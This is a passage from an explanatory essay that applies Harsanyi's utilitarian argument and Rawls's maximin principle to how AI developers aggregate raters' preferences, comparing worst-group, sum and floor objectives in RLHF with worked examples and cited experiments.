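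The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But it did not reliably choose the proposal that was best under both rules. In the main scenarios, it chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. People chose it 42% of the time without charts and between 64% and 76% with them. GPT-4 may simply have tended to choose equal splits. It did better with random values, while smaller models were closer to guessing. AI models have changed so much since then that these results are weak evidence about current ones.

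The choice between the two rules often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets and found that they gave different results in about 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas, but in about 1% of cases in two other datasets.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Moore and colleagues report that the philosopher Justin Bruner found participants preferred the largest total to the best minimum. In the studies of AI assistants, most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-placed players. These findings are compatible because the experiments offered different options with different trade-offs. People who want a decent minimum and a high average can choose that combination from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's list. If their only options are the largest total and help for the worst-placed, their choice will depend on how low the minimum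 is and how much of the total they must give up to raise it.

The effect of a veil also depends on what people would choose without one. A player who knows they have the densest field has a selfish reason to want the assistant's help, so hiding the fields moves choices towards the worst-placed players. An American choosing between charities may favour other Americans, so the veil moves choices towards the charity that helps a larger number of people in India. Because people become more impartial in both cases, the experiments support using a veil to reduce bias more clearly than they support maximising either the sum or the minimum.

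### Predictions or claims about reason?

Weidinger and colleagues describe Harsanyi and Rawls as making different predictions about what people would choose, which makes their theories sound easier to test than they are. Harsanyi could call participants who break the rules of expected utility theory irrational, and Rawls could answer that his parties are making a choice that binds them for life. So if most online volunteers chose differently than either theory predicts, that would not necessarily refute it.

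Experiments can still affect how convincing Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments are. Both men expected thoughtful readers to agree with them about what to choose behind the veil. Paulo and Pölzler argue that the veil supports a principle less if people usually choose something else, although there may be other arguments for the principle. Agreement counts in the principle's favour, provided that the veil removes bias and irrelevant details do not change the result. The studies that used neutral labels and those that varied the order of information give some reason to doubt the second condition.

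Disagreement among participants is a particular problem for Rawls, who wanted principles that real people could support. In Kameda's experiments, some people favoured the worst-off and others favoured the largest total. Kappes and colleagues suggest that this split casts doubt on whether everyone would agree, but they also see some common ground, since both groups paid close attention to the worst outcome.

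Rawls's psychological claims are easier to test, such as his claim that people would find it hard to keep an agreement that sacrificed them for others. Asking people to choose again after their position changes is a step towards testing that claim, but participants in study 1 of the AI assistant took about 11 minutes and could earn at most £1.50 from the harvest. To find out whether people come to resent a principle, researchers would have to study people who have lived under it for years.

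## What the two arguments tell a developer to train for

Suppose the scores of X, Y and Z accurately measure how well each model serves each group, and a point represents the same benefit to either group. Harsanyi's argument then implies fairly clearly that the developer should count the people in each group, weight the groups' scores by those numbers, and train for the highest total. That means choosing X if the groups are equal in size, and Z if group 2 makes up more than two thirds of the people.

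Harsanyi's assumptions fit a chatbot better than they fit a whole society. Rawls objected that the parties in the original position have no evidence about their chances of occupying any given position in society, but a developer can estimate the size of each group by surveying its users. The count should also include people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by its answers, such as patients whose doctor consults it.

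Edgeworth's argument that the utility standard is best for each person over many decisions looks stronger here too. Regular users ask a chatbot thousands of questions, and most of the answers matter little. Someone in the minority on jokes about religion may be in the majority on how blunt to be about a test result. But gains and losses don't balance out if the same people get the worse answer to almost every question, as speakers of a less common language might. Harsanyi would accept even this if the others gained enough, because his observer had an equal chance of being any of the users.

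### Rawls's conditions in an ordinary chat

A chatbot that people use to write emails or settle arguments about films meets none of Rawls's three conditions for using the maximin rule: the probabilities are unknown, people care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives have outcomes that people could hardly accept.

The developer could ignore the group sizes, as Weithman thinks the parties should, but the moral ideals behind that proposal set a high standard for a writing assistant.

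Z guarantees everyone a score of 4, but a 4 for a writing assistant is nothing like the secure life that Rawls's principles guarantee, and most people would be glad to have the 10.

The worst outcome under X is a score of 1, so the model is almost useless to group 2. That is annoying, but they can ignore a bad answer, rephrase the question or use another company's model. If they can switch, competition may protect them better than a worst-group objective would. Suppose a rival offers the mirror image of X, which scores 1 for group 1 and 10 for group 2. Everyone can then choose a model that scores 10. If both companies trained for the worst-served group and released Z, everyone would get 4. But competition protects group 2 only if some company finds them worth serving. Every company may neglect a small or poor group, especially if they all hire raters from the same places.

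A single company could also offer each group its own model. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that this is easy when the groups do not overlap. But people belong to several groups at once, and covering every combination of K groups can take up to 2^K separate rounds of learning (1,024 for ten groups), each with a smaller share of the data.

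The strains of commitment are slight as well, since a disappointed user can cancel a subscription.

The conditions fit much better when a model is used to help decide who gets benefits, to advise patients or to direct police patrols. A claimant cannot take their case to a rival benefits agency. Someone who follows bad advice about a drug may suffer permanent harm, and people whom the police stop because of a prediction never chose to use the model. People could hardly accept these outcomes. They might also care little about doing better than the minimum if it was a safe dose or the money they were entitled to. The condition about probabilities still fits poorly because the developer can estimate the group sizes, but Rawls came to give that condition only a minor role.

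Harsanyi's argument leads to a different recommendation in these cases too. If X wrongly denied benefits to many members of group 2, an accurate score for that group might be −100 instead of 1, and X's average with groups of equal size would fall from 5.5 to −45. A developer therefore doesn't need maximin to protect people from disasters, as long as the scores reflect how bad the disasters are. The two arguments lead to different recommendations mainly when the losses are smaller.

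### AI as part of society's basic institutions

Rawls limited the difference principle to society's major institutions, which he called its *basic structure*. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems now belong to that structure. Institutions consist of people and technology working together. When a court uses a risk score to decide who gets bail, the score becomes part of how the court assigns rights.

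Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, draws two tests from Rawls: whether a practice helps to maintain *background justice*, and whether it has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Background justice can erode when many transactions, each fair, add up to such large inequalities that some people have to accept whatever the rich and powerful offer. A just society regulates its main institutions to prevent this.

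Gabriel thinks that systems used in welfare, lending, insurance and criminal justice now pass both tests. They also change the people they assess. In an example Gabriel takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a lender that labels someone a risk charges them more, which makes them more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change it.

If Gabriel is right, these systems must respect basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and their operators must be able to justify them publicly. The difference principle then requires each system to leave the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. A benefits system that is slightly better for poor claimants than the old paper forms could still fail this test if another design would help them more. Gabriel adds that a government cannot always repair the damage later by redistributing money,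 because some of it is to people's self-respect.

This is a good argument for holding an automated benefits system to Rawls's standard, but it does not easily extend to a general-purpose chatbot. Gabriel accepts that the case for applying the standard to AI outside key institutions is "somewhat inconclusive". Search and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly, since they influence what people believe and want, but it is less clear that background justice depends on them. Gabriel compares these systems to the news media, which Rawls left outside the basic structure but still expected to be compatible with fair elections.

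Philosophers also disagree about whether private companies can belong to the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, reports that some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others include any institution that affects people's lives deeply enough. Rawls's own statements on this partly conflict. Westerstrand takes the broader view and applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI.

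On the narrower view, the difference principle applies to a benefits agency but not to the company that sold it a model. This division of responsibility seems sensible for a general-purpose model, because the same model may write poems for one customer and screen claims for another, and the agency knows much more about its claimants than the company does. The company would still owe the agency honest evidence about how the model treats different groups.

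Westerstrand also discusses Sen's objection that Rawls's theory does not work well globally. Rawls wrote about the members of one society, who share a government and an economy. A chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries, and it is unclear which country's least advantaged members the developer should put first. Rawls also replied to Harsanyi that maximin is not for small-scale decisions, which is another reason to doubt that he would have applied it to a product.

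Even a company that accepts the difference principle should not assume that the principle requires a worst-group objective. A worst-group objective favours whichever group the model serves worst, which might be corporate lawyers who dislike its warnings rather than people with little income or wealth. It also puts no limit on what the developer may do to raise the lowest score. Westerstrand's first guideline is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. This rules out mass surveillance even if the least advantaged would benefit. A developer would have to add that restriction to a worst-group objective separately.

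### The minimum of what?

A developer who wants to give priority to the worst-off position still has to decide what counts as a position. It could be the result of a single answer, a group's average result over all prompts, or a person's life as a whole, which many other systems also affect.

Suppose half of all prompts are medical questions and half are requests for jokes, and the developer is choosing among three new models, R, S and T. The second and third columns show the scores for groups 1 and 2. Suppose also that the other systems in people's lives, such as those that banks and employers use, are worth 2 points to group 1 and 10 to group 2.

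| Model | Medical questions | Jokes | Lowest score for each answer, averaged | Lowest group average | Lowest total with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 2 | **5** | 7 |
| S | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | **4** | 4 | 6 |
| T | 7, 3 | 5, 3 | 3 | 3 | **8** |

S is best if the developer looks at each answer separately, because it never favours one group over the other. R is best if the developer looks at group averages, because each group does badly on one kind of question and well on the other. T is best if the developer also counts other systems, because it does most for group 1, which those systems serve badly.

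The sum avoids this problem. R's two group averages add up to 10, T's to 9 and S's to 8. Counting the other systems adds 12 to each total without changing their order. A team working on one part of a model can therefore maximise the total for that part without knowing about the rest, provided the benefits of different systems simply add up. A team that wants to raise the lowest position in society has to know how everyone else is treating the people in it.

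Rawls's argument is about whole lives, so it supports the last column. Few developers could fill that column in, and none controls what banks and employers do. Maximizing the minimum for each answer is furthest from what Rawls had in mind. It would be an odd way to choose jokes, but it makes more sense for questions where a single bad answer can ruin someone's life.

Engineers have used different versions of maximin but have said little about how they differ. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' average scores and train on the group with the lowest. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) takes the lowest score separately for each answer.

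### From Rawls's idea to trained models

AI researchers were interested in both theories before chatbots became popular. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2014, Hibbard (2015) argued for utilitarian ethics in AI and discussed how to build Rawls's theory of justice into AI designs. By 2022, Bakker and colleagues had proposed learning several reward functions for people who disagree and then combining them, to help language models find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

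Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model directly on the worst-group objective in 2024. After an experiment with film reviews, they ran a larger one with Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate raters with conflicting tastes. Their method does not require labels showing which group each rater belongs to. It starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. After four rounds it had sorted every simulated rater correctly. Real people would probably be harder to sort because their tastes are less consistent.

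They also trained a single reward model on pooled labels and varied the mix of raters. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so with a two-to-one majority the reward model was already no better than guessing for the minority. Between the first row and the last, accuracy rose by about five percentage points for the majority and fell by 28 for the minority.

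Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. On one of three datasets, the model trained for the worst-served group won 57.8% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 55.6% by the minority's. The model trained on pooled labels with a 10:1 majority won 56.0% and 45.0%. Protecting the minority did not hurt the majority in this comparison, although a pooled model with a 6:1 majority did slightly better by the majority's standards, at 58.1%. The researchers used only 50 test prompts, so chance could explain the gap on any one dataset, but the minority did best under worst-group training on all three.

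Much of this improvement may have come from balancing the data rather than from putting the worst group first. When the pooled labels came equally from both groups, the minority's win rate on that dataset was 52.6%, which closes about 70% of the gap between 45.0% and 55.6%. On the other two datasets, balanced labels closed about 45% and 80% of the gap. A developer can therefore do a good deal for a minority by collecting more of its judgements. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses how to divide a feedback budget among different kinds of people.

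The experiment also did not compare the worst-group objective with a true sum. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled training, which under ideal conditions ranks answers by their Borda scores, favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels affects people's welfare exactly as if it chose a random rater for each question and copied that rater's choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who cares ten times as much as another person may then have only about twice as much influence, whereas Harsanyi would give them ten times as much. Beating pooled training is therefore weak evidence against his theory.

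*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds on this method, which it calls the de facto framework for treating people with different preferences fairly, but tries to correct errors in the reward models the method learns. If each group has a separate reward model, a small group's model has few labels to learn from, so SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging systematically underserves minority groups, though the study uses controlled data and changes only how the reward model learns.

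Papers like these usually justify their objective in a sentence or two. Chakraborty and colleagues cite an egalitarian rule from Sen's work. Srewa and colleagues say that the minimum ensures "no group is left behind" but may be too conservative, and that the average gives balanced representation but may hide a group's needs. Wojtowicz and colleagues support the sum with one sentence about Harsanyi's theorem, and *The Sign Estimator* supports it with a paragraph. That is enough to motivate an experiment, but a company choosing an objective for a widely used model would need to say more, including why it measures the minimum at one level rather than another.

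### The moral standard and the training formula

A developer's moral standard determines which finished model is best, but the formula that training maximises does not have to match that standard. A teacher who wants the highest class average may spend most of the lesson with the weakest students, because they have the most room to improve. Similarly, a utilitarian may train to maximise the worst-served group's benefit if that produces the highest total, and someone who cares most about that group may train to maximise the average if the group ends up better off.

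Both situations seem to occur in practice. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small language models on international survey questions, treating each country as a group. In one task, a model predicted what share of people would choose each answer and was scored for each country on how close the prediction came to that country's views. In the other, the model ranked the answers by popularity. A perfect score in either task is 1.

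| Task | Model | Average-trained: mean | Average-trained: worst country | Minimum-trained: mean | Minimum-trained: worst country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Gemma 2 2B | **0.839** | **0.812** | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| Shares | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 | **0.802** | 0.826 | 0.801 |
| Shares | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726 | 0.706 | **0.810** | **0.786** |
| Ranking | Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 | 0.359 | **0.475** | **0.420** |
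| Ranking | Llama 3.2 3B | **0.526** | 0.417 | 0.451 | **0.431** |
| Ranking | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 | 0.353 | **0.422** | **0.409** |

Only the fifth row shows a real conflict, where a utilitarian should prefer the Llama model trained on the average and someone who puts the worst-served country first should prefer the one trained on the minimum. Training on the minimum gave better results by both standards in the third, fourth and sixth rows. Training on the average was better by both in the first row, but the difference was too small to mean much.

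The large gap in the third row probably has little to do with fairness. Before any training, the Qwen model scored 0.730 on average and 0.723 for the worst country. Training on the average left it slightly worse, so that run seems to have failed. The experiment also differs from ordinary use, because the models were predicting survey answers rather than helping anyone.

Srewa and colleagues suggest that training on the minimum can fail to raise the minimum because the model learns only from the lowest-scoring group at each step and ignores what it could learn from the others. It may also fail because the training used the lowest score for each answer, while the researchers judged the finished models by the lowest country average.

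Their own method keeps a running record of each group's scores and gives more weight to groups that have done badly. A group with a record of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a record of 0.8. Because the weights are small, the combined reward is close to a weighted sum, and once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average. In all six rows of the table, this method produced a higher mean and a higher score for the worst-scoring country than either alternative. The results were more mixed on a second set of surveys, which covered demographic groups in the United States.

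*TriAlign* (2026) describes a method, inspired by the Nash objective, that sums the logarithms of the groups' scores. A small constant is added to each score so that the logarithm never becomes infinite. The stated reason for not using the average is that it may favour majorities and groups that already do well.

The way a developer estimates people's interests can matter as much as the formula for combining them. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to make plans for groups of travellers, using four ways of scoring the plans. All four raised the groups' overall utility above its starting level of 6.17. Three made the plans less fair, possibly because errors in the scores led the model to favour whoever was easiest to please. The fourth, which kept the AI judge's scoring separate from the step that combined the travellers' interests, raised utility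 to 7.07 and the fairness score from 48.11 to 49.82.

A developer should therefore train several models, each with a different formula, and compare the results by its own moral standard. Zhong and colleagues have worked out in theory how to learn separate rewards and optimise their sum, product or minimum, so a developer could try all three.

### The highest total above a floor

A developer can also combine the two ideas by maximising the total while guaranteeing every group a minimum:

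maximise V₁ + V₂, subject to V₁ ≥ b and V₂ ≥ b

Here b is the floor. In the running example, a floor of 3 rules out X, and Y then beats Z by 9 to 8.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. In the example, the developer could drop the floor and instead add a bonus of η × (V₂ − 3), where η is the extra weight on group 2. If η is 1, each model scores 9:

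- **X:** 11 + (1 − 3) = 9
- **Y:** 9 + (3 − 3) = 9
- **Z:** 8 + (4 − 3) = 9

X wins with a smaller η and Z wins with a larger one, so a fixed weight can make Y tie with the others but never win. The developer therefore has to enforce the floor directly, for example by raising group 2's weight whenever its score falls below 3 and lowering it again afterwards. The value of η also gives the amount by which the total falls for each extra point guaranteed to the worst-served group, which here is one point. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each rise in the floor lowers the total by at least as much as any earlier rise of the same size.

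The plain sum and the worst-group objective are the two ends of this scale. A floor of 1 or less rules nothing out, so X wins. A floor of 4 leaves only Z, and no model can meet a floor of 5. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that trains towards thresholds on several objectives. If the threshold is close to the highest achievable minimum, the model comes close to that minimum too. With two objectives, a threshold that is off by 0.1 leaves the model at most about 0.24 below that minimum.

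Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how well different rules would serve that person, without training a language model. A score of zero meant that the model did no better than picking between two answers at random. Maximising the total left some people below zero, and so did pooled training. A floor prevented this, but the average fell further as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose preferences could be met only by serving everyone else much worse.

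Whether to accept that loss depends on who those people are. They may have unusual needs, or they may enjoy answers that insult others. A floor for each individual protects both kinds of people, so a developer who sets one also needs something like Harsanyi's rule against counting malicious preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a developer can set floors for groups instead, which prevents one unusual person from limiting how well the model serves everyone else but no longer protects that person.

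Harsanyi could not accept a floor as a moral principle. Like the worst-group objective, a floor violates the vNM independence axiom, because a coin toss between two outcomes can meet the floor on average even when neither outcome does. But a utilitarian may want a floor as a practical safeguard. Reward models are often least accurate for small groups, and a developer who trusts every estimate may sacrifice such a group for gains that do not exist.

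Rawls rejected a similar combination, restricted utility, for society's basic structure, partly because he feared that a guaranteed minimum would not stop people from becoming withdrawn. That worry is serious for a benefits system, but people seem unlikely to withdraw from society because a chatbot's jokes suit others better. Outside the basic structure, then, a Rawlsian has little reason to insist on the highest possible minimum and can accept the highest total that leaves everyone a decent minimum. Most groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments made much the same choice about income.

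The developer still has to decide where to set the floor. For ordinary chat, zero, meaning no worse than having no model, seems the least a developer should offer, and X would meet it. Medical advice and decisions about benefits call for a much higher floor. If a developer decided that a safe medical answer required a score of 4, only Z would pass, so a utilitarian and a Rawlsian who accepted that floor would both have to choose Z.

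## Whether raters' preferences can stand in for life prospects

The scores of X, Y and Z have so far measured how well each model serves people. Developers rarely have such scores. They usually have labels from raters, who may choose an answer for reasons that have little to do with anyone's benefit, including their own. Harsanyi and Rawls argued about what people would want for their own lives, so a developer who uses labels in place of life prospects needs to know what the labels measure.

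### What a rater's choice can express

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a bishop. One answer is a joke, and the other politely declines. A rater who chooses the joke may be expressing any of these:

- **A welfare preference:** the rater would enjoy getting the joke.
- **An all-things-considered preference:** the rater thinks it better overall for chatbots to tell such jokes, after allowing for how everyone else would feel about them.
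- **A judgement against a standard:** the rater thinks the joke counts as harmless under the instructions, whether or not they like it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw these distinctions and point out that the three can differ for the same rater. A rater may laugh at the joke, wish that chatbots didn't tell it, and still mark it as harmless. Harsanyi's theorem most naturally concerns welfare preferences, but the raters who train language models typically judge answers against standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

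Confusing them can mislead a developer. In an example from the same paper, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers gives a reasonable estimate of how much users would enjoy the model, but it doesn't show whether releasing the model would be best overall, because nobody asked about the writers who hold the copyright.

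Raters may also switch between these without telling anyone. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite evidence that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have. In their own experiments, people compared routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Changing only the wording of the question brought people's choices closer to the formula the researchers had in mind, though not in every setting.

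### Why a developer should listen to raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what reason a developer has to follow a rater's judgement and describes three possible roles for raters.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. The InstructGPT team took this view, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They favoured applicants whose labels matched their own. If a rater misjudges what the developer would want, the developer has no reason to let the rater's judgement stand.

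Under *evidence*, raters help the developer find something out. They may know whether a medical claim is true, or whether people in their community would find a word offensive. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project here, because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

Under *authority*, raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. A single contractor has no such right, but a group might gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

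These roles require different hiring practices and responses to disagreement. A company that drops raters for disagreeing with its staff cannot fairly present those who remain as representatives of the public. If it does, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control over it.

The veil of ignorance has little to do with extension, in which raters judge what the developer would want. When two raters disagree about that, at least one of them is wrong, and there are no competing interests to balance. Whether the developer should impose its own views on users is still a moral question, but combining the raters' labels differently would not answer it.

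### Harsanyi's observer among the raters

Harsanyi's premise that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone makes sense for a chatbot's users, because each of them will be better or worse off depending on what the chatbot writes.

Imagining that one might turn out to be any member of a group makes much less sense when the group is raters. Suppose 10,000 farmers use a chatbot for advice about maize, and the developer pays 50 office workers in a distant city to compare its answers. The office workers get the same pay whichever answer wins, so an observer who might turn out to be any of them has no personal reason to care whether the maize grows. Giving the 50 raters equal weight therefore does not give equal weight to the farmers' interests. The raters could still try to predict which answers would help which farmers, and the developer could average the predicted benefits over all 10,000,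 but the raters would then only be supplying evidence about the farmers' interests.

All-things-considered preferences cause a different problem, double counting. Adler explains that, for Harsanyi, a view about what is best overall results from imagining other people's lives, so it should not also be an input to that exercise. Suppose a rater called Ruth enjoys jokes about bishops but votes against them because they upset believers. An observer who imagines being each believer already counts that upset. If the observer also imagines being Ruth and treats her vote as part of her own good, the observer counts the believers' upset a second time.

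If all raters carried out Harsanyi's exercise perfectly and compared lives in the same way, they would agree, and there would be no need to average their conclusions. When they disagree, the average does not measure how well a person could expect to fare with an equal chance of living any of the lives affected.

Judgements against a standard do not fit the premises at all. If a rater wrongly thinks that a dose is safe, being overruled by the developer does not affect how well that rater's life goes, unless they are the patient. The observer gains nothing by turning out to be the rater whose judgement prevailed. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives a developer no reason to average such judgements, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

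### Preferences about how other people should live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, argued that a utilitarian should ignore some preferences even when people sincerely hold them. He imagined a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want the government to give her preferences twice the usual weight. If the government counts these people's preferences about Sarah, she gets more than she otherwise would, even though the official rule treats everyone alike. Dworkin had earlier called this a form of double counting, because Sarah's wishes count once through her and again through her admirers.

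Hostile preferences can do the same in reverse. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, and 20 of them want it to write love stories about gay couples. Each of the 20 would gain 5 points from this, for a total of 100. Another 60 would never ask for such a story but dislike the thought of anyone else reading one. Each of them would gain 2 points from a ban, for a total of 120, so a developer that counts every preference would train the chatbot to refuse. If only 49 people objected, the developer would allow the stories, so the 20 readers' access depends on how many other people disapprove.

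The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preferences are counted twice, and that the government undercounts Sarah's admirers if it discards what they want for her. Dworkin answered that preferences are not like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up their vote, but someone who reports an extra preference on her behalf still has all their other preferences counted, which gives them more influence overall. He accepted that Hart's point would have some force if the government were counting votes.

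A rater's label is more like a vote. Suppose all 100 users compare a gay love story with a refusal. The 60 who object to the story choose the refusal, the 20 readers choose the story, and the other 20 might split evenly, so the refusal wins 70 to 30. Something still seems wrong, because people who would never see the story have decided whether others may have it. The charge of double counting doesn't explain this problem, since each person's label counts only once.

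In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, since it assumes that these preferences ought not to count. The stronger objection is to their content. Utilitarianism appeals to people because it gives everyone's interests equal weight, and a wish that some people should have less because of who they are denies them that weight. A utilitarian can count such wishes without contradiction, but becomes "in part, a political pollster" who acts on views because they are popular, even while believing them false. This objection fits Harsanyi's own decision to exclude malicious preferences, and later all preferences about other people's lives.

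Chang also warns against excluding too much. Whether to exclude a preference should depend on whose life it concerns. A vegetarian may want recipes without meat for moral reasons, but the preference is about what the vegetarian eats. A developer that ignored it because the reasons were moral would be overriding a choice the user is entitled to make.

We can rarely tell this from labels. Dworkin saw a similar difficulty with public displays of pornography, which people may dislike because of their own tastes, because they condemn those who enjoy it, or both. He doubted that anyone could fully separate these motives, even in themselves, so he suggested allowing restrictions that do no serious damage to the people who lose out. For example, a town could limit the sale of pornography to certain districts but could not stop sellers from mailing it in plain wrappers.

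The chatbot in the example could similarly leave romance out of its ordinary answers and write it whenever a user asks, for gay and straight couples alike. The developer could also ask raters "Would you want this answer if you had asked?" instead of "Which answer is better?", because raters are less likely to answer the first question with opinions about other people.

### When raters are judging facts

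Pooling labels is easier to defend when the question has a correct answer. According to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if independent judges are each right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one judge, and its chances improve as judges are added. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 25 about 98%.

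This argument needs no veil of ignorance, because the developer follows the majority for being probably right, whatever the raters' own interests are. But the theorem also implies that if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 15%. This could happen with a common misconception about medicine. The raters must also judge independently, since 25 raters who all looked up the answer on the same website provide little more evidence than one.

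Weighting raters equally is often a mistake here. Suppose a doctor who is right 95% of the time says that a dose is safe, and four other raters who are each right 60% of the time say that it isn't. If their judgements are independent and the two answers seemed equally likely at first, the doctor's judgement multiplies the odds that the dose is safe by 19, and the other four together divide them by about 5. There is then about a 79% chance that the dose is safe, although four of the five raters think it isn't. Harsanyi's observer would want the developer to listen to the doctor, because any of the users might need the right answer.

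Coyne distinguishes facts of this sort from facts about what a community thinks. If the developer wants to know whether people find a word offensive, it is useful to know that 40% say yes, and recording only the majority's "no" would lose that. For such questions, raters should be typical of the community, and expertise matters less.

The people most exposed to a harm may also be the best at recognising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who mostly fail to notice demeaning or antisemitic material. A developer that follows the majority will train a model to produce more of this material. The developer can justify giving extra weight to raters from the groups concerned simply because they are more likely to be right, even if doing so looks like putting the worst-off first.

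### The least satisfied are not always the least advantaged

Rawls's parties compare positions by primary goods such as rights and income, which can differ greatly from satisfaction with a chatbot. Suppose wealthy investors and people claiming benefits both use a chatbot for financial advice. The investors, who have excellent accountants, find it disappointing, while the claimants, who have never had an adviser, are grateful for any help. The developer can make only one improvement.

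| Improvement | Investors' rating | Claimants' rating | Investors' extra income per year | Claimants' extra income per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | £0 | £0 |
| Better tax planning | **6** | 7 | £4,000 | £0 |
| Better advice on benefits | 3 | **8** | £0 | £900 |

Training for the least satisfied group selects tax planning, because that raises the lowest rating from 3 to 6. The difference principle, if it applies here at all, selects advice on benefits. Tax planning also has the higher total rating, 13 to 11, assuming the groups are equal in size. Harsanyi might well reject that result too, since an extra £900 may do a claimant more good than £4,000 does an investor. The developer cannot tell this from the ratings.

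People often adapt their preferences to what is available to them, as Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. A group that has learned to expect little may therefore give high ratings to poor service. A worst-group objective that relies on ratings will then give no priority to the group that most needs help.

### How one mistaken rater can get a veto

A user with a cold asks whether antibiotics will cure it. They won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics work against bacteria. Five raters score two answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. The fifth rater once took antibiotics just before a cold went away and believes they work on colds.

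| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics do not cure colds" | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | **36** | 1 |
| "Antibiotics may well help" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 | **2** |

Maximising the lowest score selects the false answer. Maximising the product of the scores selects the true one, by 5,832 to 288. But if rater 5 had scored the true answer 0, its product would be 0 and the false answer would win under this rule too.

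Hiring more raters makes the minimum rating more likely to reflect somebody's error, even though it makes the majority more reliable. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake about an answer, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23% with five raters and about 92% with 50.

Rawls had a reason to protect the person in the worst position, because that person has to live with the result. Rater 5 does not, but the user with the cold may take a useless drug and suffer its side effects.

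Most worst-group objectives average the scores within each group before taking the minimum, so a single person usually cannot decide the outcome, but a mistaken group still can. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, group raters by their choices. On medical questions, that method could put people who share a false belief into their own group and then train the model to please them.

Some people should perhaps have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be entitled to refuse the use of their work, however many readers would enjoy it. But the copyright holders' claim depends on a right that the model would infringe, whereas rater 5 has only an opinion. Low scores can still be a useful warning. If the dissenting rater is a pharmacist who has noticed a dangerous drug interaction, the developer should investigate before training on the answer. A developer can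 use the minimum score to decide which answers to check without using it as the training objective.

### Room for every moral view

A defender of Rawls could concede that his argument doesn't apply to judgements of fact and still apply it to moral disagreement. Rawls's parties insist on equal liberty of conscience because they do not know which religion is theirs. People behind a veil also wouldn't know whether they approve of jokes about bishops, or what they think about abortion or assisted dying. So it seems reasonable for them to want a chatbot that leaves room for whichever view turns out to be theirs.

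The best way to connect Rawls's argument to raters' moral views is to rely on the claim that people have an important interest in being able to live by their own convictions. That claim is plausible whatever the raters were asked, and it doesn't require treating a rater's opinion as a measure of how well that person's life is going.

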